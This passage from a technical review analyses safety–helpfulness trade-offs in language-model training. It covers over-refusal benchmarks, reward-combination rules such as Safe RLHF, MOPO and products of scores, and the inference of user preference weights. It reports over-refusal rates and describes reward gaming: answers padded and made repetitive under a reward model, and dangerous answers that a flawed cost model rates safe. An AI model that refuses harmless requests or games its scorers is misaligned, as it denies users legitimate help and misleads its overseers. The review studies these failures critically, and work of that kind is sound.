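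Researchers usually measure over-refusal together with the refusal of unsafe requests, because a model can get a perfect result on one of them by refusing everything or nothing. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) calculates over-refusal from the safe prompts alone and argues for reporting the two rates separately. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests refused 23 of the safe prompts (9.2%) and 152 of the unsafe ones (76.0%).

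Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.836 between the two across the models it tested. A simple model of refusal can account for this. Suppose a language model refuses any request whose suspiciousness exceeds a threshold, and that suspiciousness follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another for harmful ones, with averages two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises these figures to 93% and 31%. But if better training widened the gap between the averages to three standard deviations, a model with a halfway threshold would refuse 93% of harmful requests and only 7% of harmless ones.

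Changing the preference weights can move the threshold, whereas telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately reduces both kinds of error. The correlation in *SSP-Bench* is what we would expect if current models differ more in their thresholds than in how accurately they tell these requests apart. But the correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show how much more any one of them would over-refuse if it were made safer.

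*RefusalBench* (2026) scores 18 leading models on prompts about biological research by subtracting each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful work. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. In the example above, the two thresholds would score 0.68 and 0.62, and the better-trained model would score 0.87. This method counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which a biologist with a legitimate purpose might dispute.

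Refusal rates also vary widely by topic, which an average doesn't show. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A history teacher could therefore have harmless questions refused more often than a crime novelist using the same model.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because a model can look well calibrated on one and over-refuse heavily on another. OR-Bench, another common test, contains a large set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse, a harder subset of about a thousand, and a set of toxic prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared five models on OR-Bench and XSTest and found that several refused considerably more often on XSTest. It attributes this to alarming words, which can trigger a refusal even when the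 meaning is clearly harmless.

Some apparent over-refusals may be correct, because the benchmark can label harmful prompts as safe. *DDOR* (2026) tested OR-Bench's method of filtering out unsafe prompts and found that it kept 28.28% of the harmful ones as "safe". The share of the final benchmark that is mislabelled also depends on how many candidate prompts were harmful. If one in ten were harmful and the filter kept every safe one, about 3% of the final set would be mislabelled. Such errors could still account for much of a model's over-refusal rate if that rate is only a few per cent.

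The scorer also has to match the question. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier correctly labels a needless refusal as safe content, so it misses over-refusal. A developer who checks a safety-heavy mixture with such a classifier will see no problem. Even with a suitable scorer, one run of these benchmarks gives a pair of rates for one fixed model. A preference-conditioned model has a different pair at each mixture, so a figure such as 9.2% would describe only one mixture.

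### Long and repetitive answers

Padding can make two qualities appear to conflict when they may not. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, came across this while trying to predict which pairs of qualities a model can improve together. They used seven pairs, each combining helpfulness with another quality. Four came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers, and three from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 did so. None of the seven involved safety. (A separate experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness asked how to cover many mixtures with a few trained models.)

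Before training, the researchers took two measurements for each pair of qualities. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in the dataset in which the answer that is better on one quality is worse on the other. The score correlation is the correlation between the two qualities' scores across the starting model's answers to 400 prompts, with one answer per prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities, rated the answers. A high correlation and a low conflict rate should mean that the qualities improve together.

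They then used MODPO to train separate seven-billion-parameter models at helpfulness weights between 0.1 and 0.9, and scored the answers with ArmoRM. For verbosity they trained in both directions, towards longer and towards shorter answers, which makes eight settings:

| Paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
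| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and the rest on correctness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Brevity, which had the highest conflict rate, clearly traded off against helpfulness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and were less helpful than the starting model's. At 0.8, they averaged 217 words and were more helpful than the starting model's, but ArmoRM also rated them wordier.

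On UltraFeedback, correlation and conflict rate did not predict the losses. All three pairs had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, yet the second quality in each pair fell below the starting model's level at every weight. When the second quality was honesty or instruction-following, helpfulness also fell at every weight. A trade-off can't explain a loss on both qualities, because the starting model was better on both.

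The answers had become much longer. In the honesty pair at a helpfulness weight of 0.1, they averaged 897 words, compared with 234 for the starting model, and 96.5% of them repeated a four-word sequence, up from 48%. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore regenerated the answers from the same trained models, penalizing repetition and blocking any repeated four-token sequence. Average length fell by roughly half on both datasets. HelpSteer scores hardly changed, while on UltraFeedback the average scores for both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15 in every pair.

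The fairest comparison is with the starting model's answers generated under the same restrictions. The trained models scored higher than the starting model on both qualities at every weight for honesty and for instruction-following, though honesty improved only slightly. Truthfulness was still lower at every weight, between 0.543 and 0.574 compared with the starting model's 0.595. Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappeared when the repetition did, but helpfulness and truthfulness may really compete to some extent.

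Tsoi and Dönmez do not settle on a cause. The new settings changed the answers' length, repetition, wording and content together, and the same reward model scored both versions. The shorter answers may be better, or ArmoRM may penalize repetition too heavily. Finding out would require an independent evaluator, such as human raters. ArmoRM's training data included both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

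They also suggest that the padding may come from the training scores, because GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback track length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer, which has a separate score for verbosity. If so, the padding is a Goodhart loss, because the training data treated length as quality. Raising the training limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which kept nearly all the answer pairs, generally made HelpSteer answers shorter and UltraFeedback answers longer.

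In a further experiment, the effect of conflict between instruction-following and helpfulness was hard to separate from the effect of answer length. The researchers trained the second reward model only on answer pairs where the two qualities disagreed. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, instruction-following rose from 0.482 to 0.511 and helpfulness fell from 0.445 to 0.412, as expected if the two really conflict. But the average answer also shrank from 714 words to 212, which may account for some of the change.

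The high correlations on UltraFeedback may also give too optimistic a picture. Like those Fu and colleagues reported, they compare answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect how easy each prompt is. The conflict rate compares answers to the same prompt, but it depends on the judgements in the dataset, including any preference for longer answers.

### Unsafe detail

Rewarding detail as helpful can also make an answer more harmful. In the *Constitutional AI* experiments, a model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful as training continued, probably because it grew more willing to assist with dangerous tasks. In an example from *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025), a thorough account of how to obtain heroin ranks below a brief remark about how people take it, because the extra detail adds to the harm. A helpfulness ranking that ignores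 harm, like the one in BeaverTails, would put the thorough account first.

Adding safety data does not always fix this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, an open model, on different combinations of data, and scored the results for helpfulness and for the safety of the generated answers:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| DPO on safety data | 4.34 | 96.91 |
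| DPO on both, simply combined | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| BFPO on both | 13.33 | 95.24 |

Simply combining the datasets produced the most helpful and least safe model, with a safety score well below the model trained without any safety data. Zhang and colleagues warn that a naive combination can train a model towards contradictory outcomes. Their own method, BFPO, scored more than 55 points higher on safety than the simple combination and only 1.38 points lower on helpfulness, so most of the safety loss was avoidable.

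The sample answers show that a model trained on combined safety and helpfulness data can be both unhelpful and unsafe, instead of the compromise a developer might expect. When asked for a Python loop, the model described types of loop but wrote no code. When asked whether cocaine or heroin feels better, it compared the two instead of discouraging their use.

Unsafe detail is harder to measure than refusal. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the correlation between two automatic judges was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. A judge can recognize a refusal fairly easily, but needs knowledge of the subject to decide whether a borderline answer gives real help with something dangerous. Published figures for unsafe compliance may therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

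*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) detects refusals by matching stock phrases, and it cautions that its refusal rates don't establish whether the remaining answers are safe or helpful. Phrase matching could also count a reply as a refusal when it opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives half the steps. *RefusalBench* counts partial compliance separately, so it can still distinguish two models that rarely refuse dual-use prompts outright if one gives partial answers more often.

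## Ways of combining the scores that protect the weaker one

A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for any score on the other, however low. Several other rules restrict this exchange. (MO-GRPO doesn't, because it still adds the scores and changes only how strongly each one drives training.)

For the locked-door question, the refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, the full answer scores 0 and 1, and the careful answer scores 0.45 on both, so no weighted sum ranks the careful answer first. Choosing the most helpful answer among those that score at least 0.4 for safety excludes the full answer and ranks the careful answer above the refusal. The difficulty is training a model to follow such a rule.

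### Safe RLHF and a limit on average harm

Safe RLHF, a method from Dai and colleagues, maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. A cost model scores the harm, giving higher costs to more harmful answers. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply, so the researchers also trained the cost model on annotators' safe and unsafe labels to give safe answers negative costs and unsafe answers positive ones. On test data, the cost model put 95.6% of answers on the right side of zero in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

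Ideally, no answer would cost more than zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the limit would have to hold for every possible response. Dai and colleagues relaxed it to a limit on the average, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r_h(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

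where $c$ is the cost and $d$ the limit. Training then maximises the average of $r_h - \lambda(c - d)$. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, much like the learned weights that Moskovitz and colleagues used to hold scores at their targets. At any given moment the model is still training on a weighted sum, with a safety weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A multiplier of 4 corresponds to 80/20.

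Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times, each time with new annotations and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they added prompts from red-teaming. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The Elo ratings from human comparisons imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the extra data, so they don't show how much the limit alone contributed.

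A comparison with fixed weights tests the limit more directly. The researchers trained models on $r_h - \nu c$ for seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100, which correspond to safety weights of about 1%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 99%. Weights of 50% and 67% gave the best balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. The other five weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other.

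In theory, under a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would have the same optimum. The advantage of Safe RLHF must therefore come from the course of training or from a weight that was not tried in the seven runs. Dai and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that once the model meets the limit, the multiplier shrinks and training stops over-optimising harmlessness. In the third round, the model became more helpful and mostly kept its existing level of harmlessness.

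### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose the limit $d$ on the average cost is zero, safe answers have a cost of −3, and dangerous ones have a cost of 9. The model can then give dangerous answers a quarter of the time, because the safe answers bring the average back to zero. The average also runs over prompts, so very safe answers about pancakes can offset dangerous ones about explosives. Adding harmless prompts to the training set therefore lets the model answer the other prompts dangerously more often, even if $d$ stays the same.

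The cost scale may not reflect severity either, since it mainly measures how much annotators agree. If they agree equally readily that an insult and instructions for a weapon are harmful, the two could have similar costs.

On the locked-door question, requiring safety to average at least 0.4 favours a mixture of extremes over the careful answer, as the weighted sum does. The most helpful policy that meets this requirement refuses 40% of the time and gives the full instructions the other 60%. Its helpfulness averages 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the careful answer.

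Errors in the cost model also change the multiplier. If the language model learns to give a kind of dangerous answer that the cost model rates as safe, the measured average cost falls and so does λ. Safety then has less weight in training while real harm is rising. If the cost model instead rates careful answers as harmful, λ can keep rising until the language model refuses. A fixed weight would not compound either error this way.

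*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that use stricter limits. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Such a constraint usually means that the model may not exceed any given cost more often than a reference model does, so safe answers can't offset dangerous ones. Both methods still depend on a cost model that assigns high costs to dangerous answers.

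### MOPO and floors that move

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, set lower bounds on the secondary qualities while maximising a primary one. With helpfulness as the primary quality, their method, MOPO, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; P_h(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_s(\pi) \ge b$$

where $P_h$ is the average probability that an annotator finds the model's answer more helpful than a comparison answer, $P_s$ is the same for safety, $b$ is the floor and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. MOPO works from annotators' comparisons and needs no separate reward models.

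Because a finite dataset gives only an estimate of $P_s$, MOPO requires a pessimistic estimate to reach the floor. It computes this estimate by reweighting the data to make safety look as bad as possible, within a set distance of the original weighting. This helps with sampling error, but much less if the annotators consistently overlooked a kind of harm.

The floor also applies only to an average, and the probability of winning a comparison doesn't measure how badly an answer fails. The full lock-picking instructions might lose every safety comparison, and a far more dangerous answer could score no lower. With a floor of 50%, the model could give answers that always lose 10% of the time if its other answers won about 56% of their comparisons. In one experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues set upper and lower limits on the length of answers. The mean lengths stayed within those limits, but an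 average constraint allows individual answers to fall outside them.

Since a suitable floor is hard to know in advance, MOPO regularly resets it to a fraction of the level an earlier version of the model reached. This prevents a sudden drop but could allow a slow decline. If the fraction is 0.9 and safety falls to the floor each time, ten resets would leave it at about 35% of its original level. Agnihotri and colleagues report stable rewards over a range of fractions and intervals, so such a decline may be uncommon in practice.

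With Zephyr-7b-beta, an open model, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, against 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM, the small steering model that takes weights as input. With Mistral-7b, PARM scored slightly higher on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness. When the researchers added humour as a third quality, MOPO beat PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17) but scored lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23). MOPO only requires harmlessness to stay above a floor, so it isn't meant to produce the most harmless model.

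### Switching from one score to the other

Meta's developers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. They combined the two by using the safety score when it was below a threshold and the helpfulness score otherwise:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if } r_s < t \\ r_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.4, the careful answer to the locked-door question receives its helpfulness score, 0.45. The full answer receives its safety score, 0, and the refusal receives its helpfulness score, also 0. The careful answer therefore scores highest. Choosing randomly between the full answer and the refusal still scores 0, because the rule applies to each answer separately.

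In this simple form, the rule removes the reward for unsafe help but doesn't guarantee a safe answer. A reply with a safety score of 0.39 would earn 0.39, more than a completely safe refusal with no helpfulness. A developer can prevent this by using only the safety score for prompts already marked as risky. But if the locked-door question is marked as risky, the refusal again gets the highest score.

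Scoring errors near the threshold have large effects. If an opening apology raised the full answer's safety score from 0 to 0.4, its reward would jump from 0 to 1, whereas in a 50/50 weighted sum the same error would add only 0.2. Safety above the threshold earns no extra reward, so training doesn't push answers well above it. Many of the helpful answers that just pass will have passed because the scorer overrated their safety, which is regressional Goodhart.

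The rule also needs a safety model that works on ordinary requests and a helpfulness model that works on hostile ones. Bai and colleagues' reward models needed both safety and helpfulness data for this. Meta's developers trained each of their reward models on some data from the other area. For the safety model, they used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI's researchers replaced the sum with a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of

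$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. The safety score measures how far an answer complies with a written content policy. Full compliance gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between.

Multiplying the two scores gives the careful answer to the locked-door question a reward of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, while the refusal and the full answer each get 0. If all three start out equally probable and β is 0.1, the optimal model under the KL penalty gives the careful answer 79% of the time, compared with 23% under the 50/50 weighted sum and 98% under the switching rule. Each answer's scores have to be multiplied before averaging across answers. An even mixture of refusals and full answers averages 0.5 on each quality, so multiplying the averages would give the mixture 0.25, more than the careful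 answer's 0.20.

Multiplying the scores gives severe violations a total near zero but doesn't set a strict minimum for safety. An answer with 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness earns 0.5, which beats a fully safe answer with 0.4 for helpfulness. An inflated safety score can also do more damage than in a sum. If an apology raises the full answer's safety score to 0.45, its product is also 0.45, more than twice the careful answer's. Errors in the helpfulness score matter little, however, when the safety scorer correctly gives an answer a score near zero.

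Yuan and colleagues also changed the helpfulness score to cover both direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with safe alternatives. The model can therefore earn reward even when the request is off limits. If a courteous refusal on the locked-door question scores 0.3 for helpfulness, its product is 0.3, and it now ranks above the careful answer.

### Safe completions against refusal training

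Before this reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" with general guidance but no operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. Their motivating case was a request for the exact specifications of a circuit to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse unsafe requests, fully answered a neutral version but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. When asked the neutral version, GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the figures and suggested manufacturers' data, safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

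In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help, though the researchers think its additional failures were probably less severe. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones.

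The evaluation rubric helps explain that last gain. The graders gave a bare refusal one point, general safety advice two, and concrete alternatives three, so a more constructive refusal counted as a large improvement. They also scored helpfulness only on answers they had judged safe, so the two models' helpfulness scores may cover different prompts.

Human reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, gave similar results. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. This is good evidence that safe-completion training as a whole improved on refusal training. It doesn't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed,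 because the example replies also changed and the researchers did not test a weighted sum.

The differences between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 were larger, but those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by nine percentage points. On prompts about biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

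OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-5 that it built safe completions into those models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) extends the idea beyond training by steering a model while it writes. The method is meant to keep the model's refusals but make them more explanatory and constructive. This aim is narrower than that of training on the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, which can also replace a refusal with partial help.

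### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Another approach changes the training steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, begin with a separate DPO loss for each quality. Each loss has a gradient, and a step against the gradient lowers that loss. The ordinary weighted step uses $g_0 = w_s g_s + w_h g_h$. If the gradients conflict, it can improve safety while making helpfulness worse, even when a nearby direction would avoid the damage. Their method, RACO, therefore uses

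$$g = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert\,\frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

where $G$ is a mixture of the two gradients that favours whichever quality the step would serve worse, and $c$ sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the mixture is 80% safety and 20% helpfulness, the two gradients each have length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.6, so they point largely against each other. A small ordinary step improves safety at a rate of 0.68 and worsens helpfulness at 0.28. With $c$ at 0.4, the corrected step improves safety at a rate of 0.51 and leaves helpfulness almost unchanged.

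The correction can override the user's weights, so RACO limits each quality's share of $G$ to its preference weight. If the user requests 80% safety and 20% helpfulness, and the correction would give safety 30% and helpfulness 70%, RACO cuts helpfulness to 20%, which leaves a ratio of three to two in favour of safety. But if the correction consists entirely of helpfulness, the limit has no effect, because the formula then rescales $G$ to a fixed length.

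Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where no small step gives a first-order improvement. RACO therefore changes how training proceeds more than it changes the objective. On the locked-door question, if the three answers' scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, each extreme answer beats the careful one 51% of the time when the judgements are weighted equally, so the careful answer still doesn't come first. RACO's benefit comes from reaching a better point in limited training, or a better one among several critical points.

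The safety experiments used BeaverTails data and four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, each with about four billion parameters. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of two other methods. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO's win rates in the eight comparisons ranged from 53% to 77%. With equal weights they ranged from 47% to 71%, and with 80% on harmlessness several were below half. Chen and colleagues report that at high harmlessness weights RACO's answers were slightly less harmless but much more helpful, so protecting the lower-weighted quality meant giving up some of the quality users had asked for most.

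Whether that trade-off was good depends on the labels. In BeaverTails, harmful detail can count as helpful, so protecting the helpfulness gradient can also protect harmful detail. RACO has no separate reward models that could go wrong, but it learns directly from the same annotators' judgements. It also gives developers another setting to choose, $c$, whose tuned value ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across models.

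### Updates that leave safety alone

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the qualities one after another and try to keep later updates from disturbing earlier ones. They first train the model for safety and decompose the resulting change in its parameters into directions, ranked by importance. They then train for helpfulness using only directions that had little effect on safety. A direction that was harmless at first can become important once training enlarges it, so they test how many directions they can enlarge before the average safety reward moves by more than a set tolerance.

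The supporting theory covers small updates. A small update that avoids every direction affecting safety to first order causes no first-order change in the safety score. For the second-order change, the proof assumes that the score never curves downwards around the current model. This assumption is doubtful after safety training, which should leave the model near a peak, where the score curves downwards in at least some directions.

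Lin and colleagues report that OrthAlign improved on the best competing methods by an average of 20.23% with two qualities and 13.96% with three. Adding it to existing methods raised harmlessness by 25.06% and helpfulness by 4.86% on average.

The method preserves what the first stage taught, including any mistakes. If safety training taught the model to refuse the locked-door question, switching to the careful answer lowers its safety score from 1 to 0.45. A tight tolerance could block that change, so the user would keep getting refusals. A model that had learned to recommend therapy to anyone who sounded upset could keep doing so for the same reason.

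### What the user can still choose

Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that users can express what they want as weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe". MOPO therefore takes no weights from users, and the developer's floors determine the balance instead. With Safe RLHF and the switching rule, whoever sets the limit or threshold before training likewise chooses the balance. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes LARA, which leaves the main model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. This could make the limit easier to adjust later.

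OpenAI's product of the two scores has no weights either, but a product can include them as exponents, $s^{w_s} h^{w_h}$. In the fishwood task, with exponents of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, the best expected output is 60% wood and 40% fish instead of all wood. On the locked-door question, though, the careful answer scores highest at every mixture except the two extremes, so most changes to the weights would not change which answer is best.

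A safety floor combined with weights keeps more of the user's choice. The developer sets a minimum safety score for every answer, and the weights decide among the answers that meet it. The table compares the rules on the locked-door question, with a floor of 0.4 and no KL penalty:

| Rule | Best behaviour | What the user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Full answer below 50% safety, refusal above | Weight |
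| Limit on average safety | 40% refusals, 60% full answers | Limit, if the developer offers it |
| Limit on every answer | Careful answer | Limit, if the developer offers it |
| Switching rule | Careful answer | Nothing |
| Product | Careful answer | Nothing, unless it has exponents |
| Weight above a floor for every answer | Careful answer below 45% safety, refusal above | Weight |

A minimum on the safety weight gives much less protection than a floor on the safety score. If users can't set the safety weight below 30%, the full answer still gets the higher blended reward at 30/70, 0.7 against 0.45 for the careful answer. A floor on the safety score excludes the full answer at every weight, provided the score is right. If an apology raises the full answer's safety score to 0.4, the answer passes the floor and gets a blended reward of 0.82 at 30/70, so a user who mostly wants helpfulness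 gets the full instructions.

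## Finding out which mixture a user wants

Any rule that lets users set the weight between safety and helpfulness needs a number for each user, but few people could say how a 70% weight on safety would change the answers they get. A developer can ask for the number, infer it from the user's choices between answers, or guess it from the request. All three methods depend on how the safety and helpfulness scores are scaled.

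### What a choice reveals about a weight

Suppose a user prefers the careful answer about the locked door, with its original scores of 0.6 on both qualities, to the other two. If the user always picks the answer with the highest blended reward, this choice implies that $w_s$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. After the developer triples the helpfulness scores, the same choice implies that $w_s$ is between 0.667 and 0.818, although the user still wants the same thing.

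More generally, suppose a developer multiplies all safety scores by $a_s$ and all helpfulness scores by $a_h$. The new weights $w'$ that preserve every choice satisfy

$$\frac{w'_s}{w'_h} = \frac{a_h}{a_s}\cdot\frac{w_s}{w_h}$$

If the helpfulness scores are tripled, a user who had chosen 80% safety and 20% helpfulness needs about 92% safety and 8% helpfulness to get the same answers. Adding a constant to either score doesn't change the answers.

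A developer can avoid this problem by storing the user's choices instead of the percentage, and recomputing the weight whenever the scores change. This also works if the reward model is retrained. Retraining may reorder the answers as well as stretch the scale, in which case no single factor could convert the old weight, but the developer can rescore the stored answers and fit a new weight.

Some comparisons narrow the range of possible weights more than others. If answer A is safer than answer B by $\Delta_s$ and less helpful by $\Delta_h$, the user prefers A when

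$$w_s > \frac{\Delta_h}{\Delta_s + \Delta_h}$$

Each comparison therefore tests one threshold. Comparing the refusal with the careful answer tests 0.6, and comparing the careful answer with the full one tests 0.4. Asking which of the two rejected answers is worse tests 0.5, which halves the remaining range. A user who prefers the refusal to the full answer has a $w_s$ between 0.5 and 0.6, and a pair with a safety gap of 0.45 and a helpfulness gap of 0.55 would halve that range. If the user made no errors and any pair could be offered, seven comparisons would locate any weight to within one percentage point.

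When one answer is better on both qualities, it is the better choice under any weighting, so a user who picks it without error reveals nothing about the weighting they want. Random pairs can therefore be of little use. In the HelpSteer data that Tsoi and Dönmez used, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in only about 3% of pairs, so 15 random comparisons would include an informative one less than half the time. Informative pairs are easier to find for safety and helpfulness, since the two scorers that Lee and colleagues compared disagreed on about three pairs in four.

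Real users also choose inconsistently. If the scores on the locked-door question are Bradley-Terry rewards, a user with a $w_s$ of 0.55 picks the refusal over the full answer only 52% of the time. Estimating that weight with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 400 such comparisons, or about five if the score gaps behind the user's choices were ten times as large. A pair of responses whose scores differ by 0.1 on each quality also tests the threshold of 0.5, but it gives about a hundredth as much information as the refusal and the full answer.

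### Weights from a handful of comparisons

Nobody will make 400 comparisons to set up a chatbot, so recent methods borrow information from other people. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's preferences combine the same few base scores in different proportions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

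Here $\phi_j$ are the base scores, which a neural network learns from many people's comparisons, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ puts on score $j$. For a new user, the method, PReF, keeps the base scores fixed and estimates only the weights, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For each next question, PReF picks the pair of answers whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, given the weights that still fit the user's earlier choices. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as over 40 random ones.

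The weights in PReF don't have to sum to one, so they can show both which mixture a user wants and how consistently the user chooses. Weights of 8 and 2 represent the same 80/20 balance as weights of 4 and 1, but a user with the larger weights picks the better answer more reliably.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The volunteers did not know that their first 15 choices would set the weights and the last 15 would test them. In the test, they preferred the tailored answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This result with real people is encouraging because the base scores came from users simulated by language models. But the study did not compare the tailored answers with ones tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain may come from changes that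 most people like.

Learned base scores also make the scale problem harder. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the factorisation is not unique. A developer can mix the base scores in new proportions, adjust the weights to compensate, and predict the same choices. A weight of 0.7 on a learned score therefore has no fixed meaning. The researchers had GPT-4 label the learned scores, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". A developer who wants a weight on safety has to set safety and helpfulness as the base scores in advance, which at least leaves fewer numbers to estimate than the six or so that were worthwhile in PReF.

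Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a similar factorisation with non-negative weights that sum to one. They learned the base scores from one group of people and then fitted weights for people outside that group. Accuracy is the share of new choices that the model predicted correctly:

| People | Comparisons per new person | One pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
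| 20 annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 participants in PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The most striking result is in the last row, a gain of ten percentage points from four comparisons per person. The data come from PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers in their own live conversations with 21 language models. If the gain holds up, personal weights could be learned from very few comparisons.

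Another analysis of PRISM, by contrast, found little benefit from personal information. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, also tried to predict people's choices in held-back conversations. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model added 1.11. They also report that *PRISM-X* (2026), which went back to 530 of the participants two years later, found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on a person's own preferences.

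The choice of pooled model probably explains some of the disagreement. The pooled model in *LoRe* fitted 4,096 numbers to about 2,500 comparisons, so it may have been a weak baseline. LoRe also learns several shared scores instead of one, which could improve its predictions even if everyone had the same weights. However, Bose and colleagues found that accuracy for new people kept rising with more comparisons from each person, which suggests that the personal weights contribute. Comparing them with average weights for every new person would show how much. Until someone reports that comparison, four choices look like too little evidence for setting anyone's safety weight.

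### Weights guessed from the request

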